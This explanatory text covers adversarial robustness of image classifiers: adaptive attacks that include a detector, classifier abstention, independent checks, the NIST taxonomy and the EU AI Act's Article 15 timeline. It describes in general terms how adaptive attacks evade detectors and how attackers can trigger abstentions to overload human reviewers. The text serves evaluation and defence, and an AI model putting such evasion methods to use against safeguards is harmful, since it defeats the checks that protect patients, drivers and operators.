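An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. If a program rejects suspicious images, the tester looks for images that fool the classifier and get past that program. Borji's out-of-distribution detector caught every altered image at first, but caught none once the attack included the detector. Likewise, a fair test of the software that Rampazzi's team changed to recognise repeated patterns would use patterns designed with knowledge of that change.

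A successful adaptive attack shows that the defence has a weakness, but a failed one may mean either that the defence is strong or that the tester tried too few ideas. Jung and Szyller add that the significance of a single failure of the defence depends on what was claimed. A claim of 70% robust accuracy already allows for failures, so one more adversarial example doesn't refute it. But a single adversarial example inside a certified region does refute the claim, because the certificate guarantees that the region contains none.

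### Declining to answer

A classifier can also abstain, giving no label and passing the case to a person or a safer procedure. Suppose classifier B abstains on 45 of its 60 mistakes in the paired test and on 30 of its 140 right answers. It then labels 125 of the 200 cases and gets 15 wrong, which lowers its error rate from 30% to 12%. But the other 75 cases, more than a third of the total, still have to be handled, and few hospitals could review that share of their scans a second time.

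The benefit of letting a classifier abstain depends on whether it can detect its likely errors. Confidence is a poor guide under attack. GoogLeNet, for example, classified an altered image of a panda as a "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. An attacker can also trigger abstentions to overload the reviewers or stop a service from working.

A system may still act when it abstains from classifying an input. A moving car whose software can't identify a sign will keep going unless its designers have programmed it to slow down or hand control to the driver. Both responses also carry risks, especially on a fast road.

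### Adding independent evidence

A second check helps most when it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if the same perturbations fool both, 10% still do. Adding another image classifier may therefore achieve little, since adversarial examples often transfer between models.

A car can check its reading of a speed limit sign against a map, and a patient's symptoms or an earlier scan can cast doubt on a diagnosis. But this independent evidence can also be wrong. A map may still show the old limit when a sign correctly shows a lower one for roadworks. Designers have to decide in advance what the system will do when its sources disagree, taking into account the harm each possible error could cause.

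### Standards and law

The United States has a common vocabulary for these problems in NIST's taxonomy of attacks and defences. NIST approved the current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025, NIST AI 100-2e2025), on 20 March 2025. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Adversarial examples come under "evasion", meaning attacks on a system that is already trained.

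Vassilev and colleagues intend the NIST taxonomy to inform later standards and guides by giving people shared terms. It is not a law, and it sets no score that a system has to reach. Vassilev says in a presentation that NIST maintains the taxonomy annually, but gives no date for the next edition. In May 2026, the OECD's policy database entry, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), still listed the 2025 edition.

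The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Suppliers must state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The article also requires protection against attacks "where appropriate". In the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, these attacks include adversarial examples, described as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

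That wording doesn't mention a small perturbation or an unchanged label, so it seems to cover invariance errors as well as sensitivity errors. Natural look-alikes aren't designed to cause mistakes, but the general duty of robustness could still apply to them.

These duties do not apply to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed both dates. The National Law Review gives 27 July 2026 as the day the change took effect. The new dates depend on the kind of system:

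- **2 December 2027** for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already come under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the later date concerns section A of Annex I. Cars are in section B, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly. Under the Act, the Commission must instead take such requirements into account when it writes rules for vehicles. How the Act applies to medical devices may change, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the list in Annex I.

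Article 15 doesn't define how much robustness is "appropriate" or how to measure it. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and a mismatch between the legal terms and the ones researchers use. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The choice of benchmark matters because one that tested only edits that preserve the meaning would give classifier A a score of 98% and not show that it misses nine out of ten real changes.
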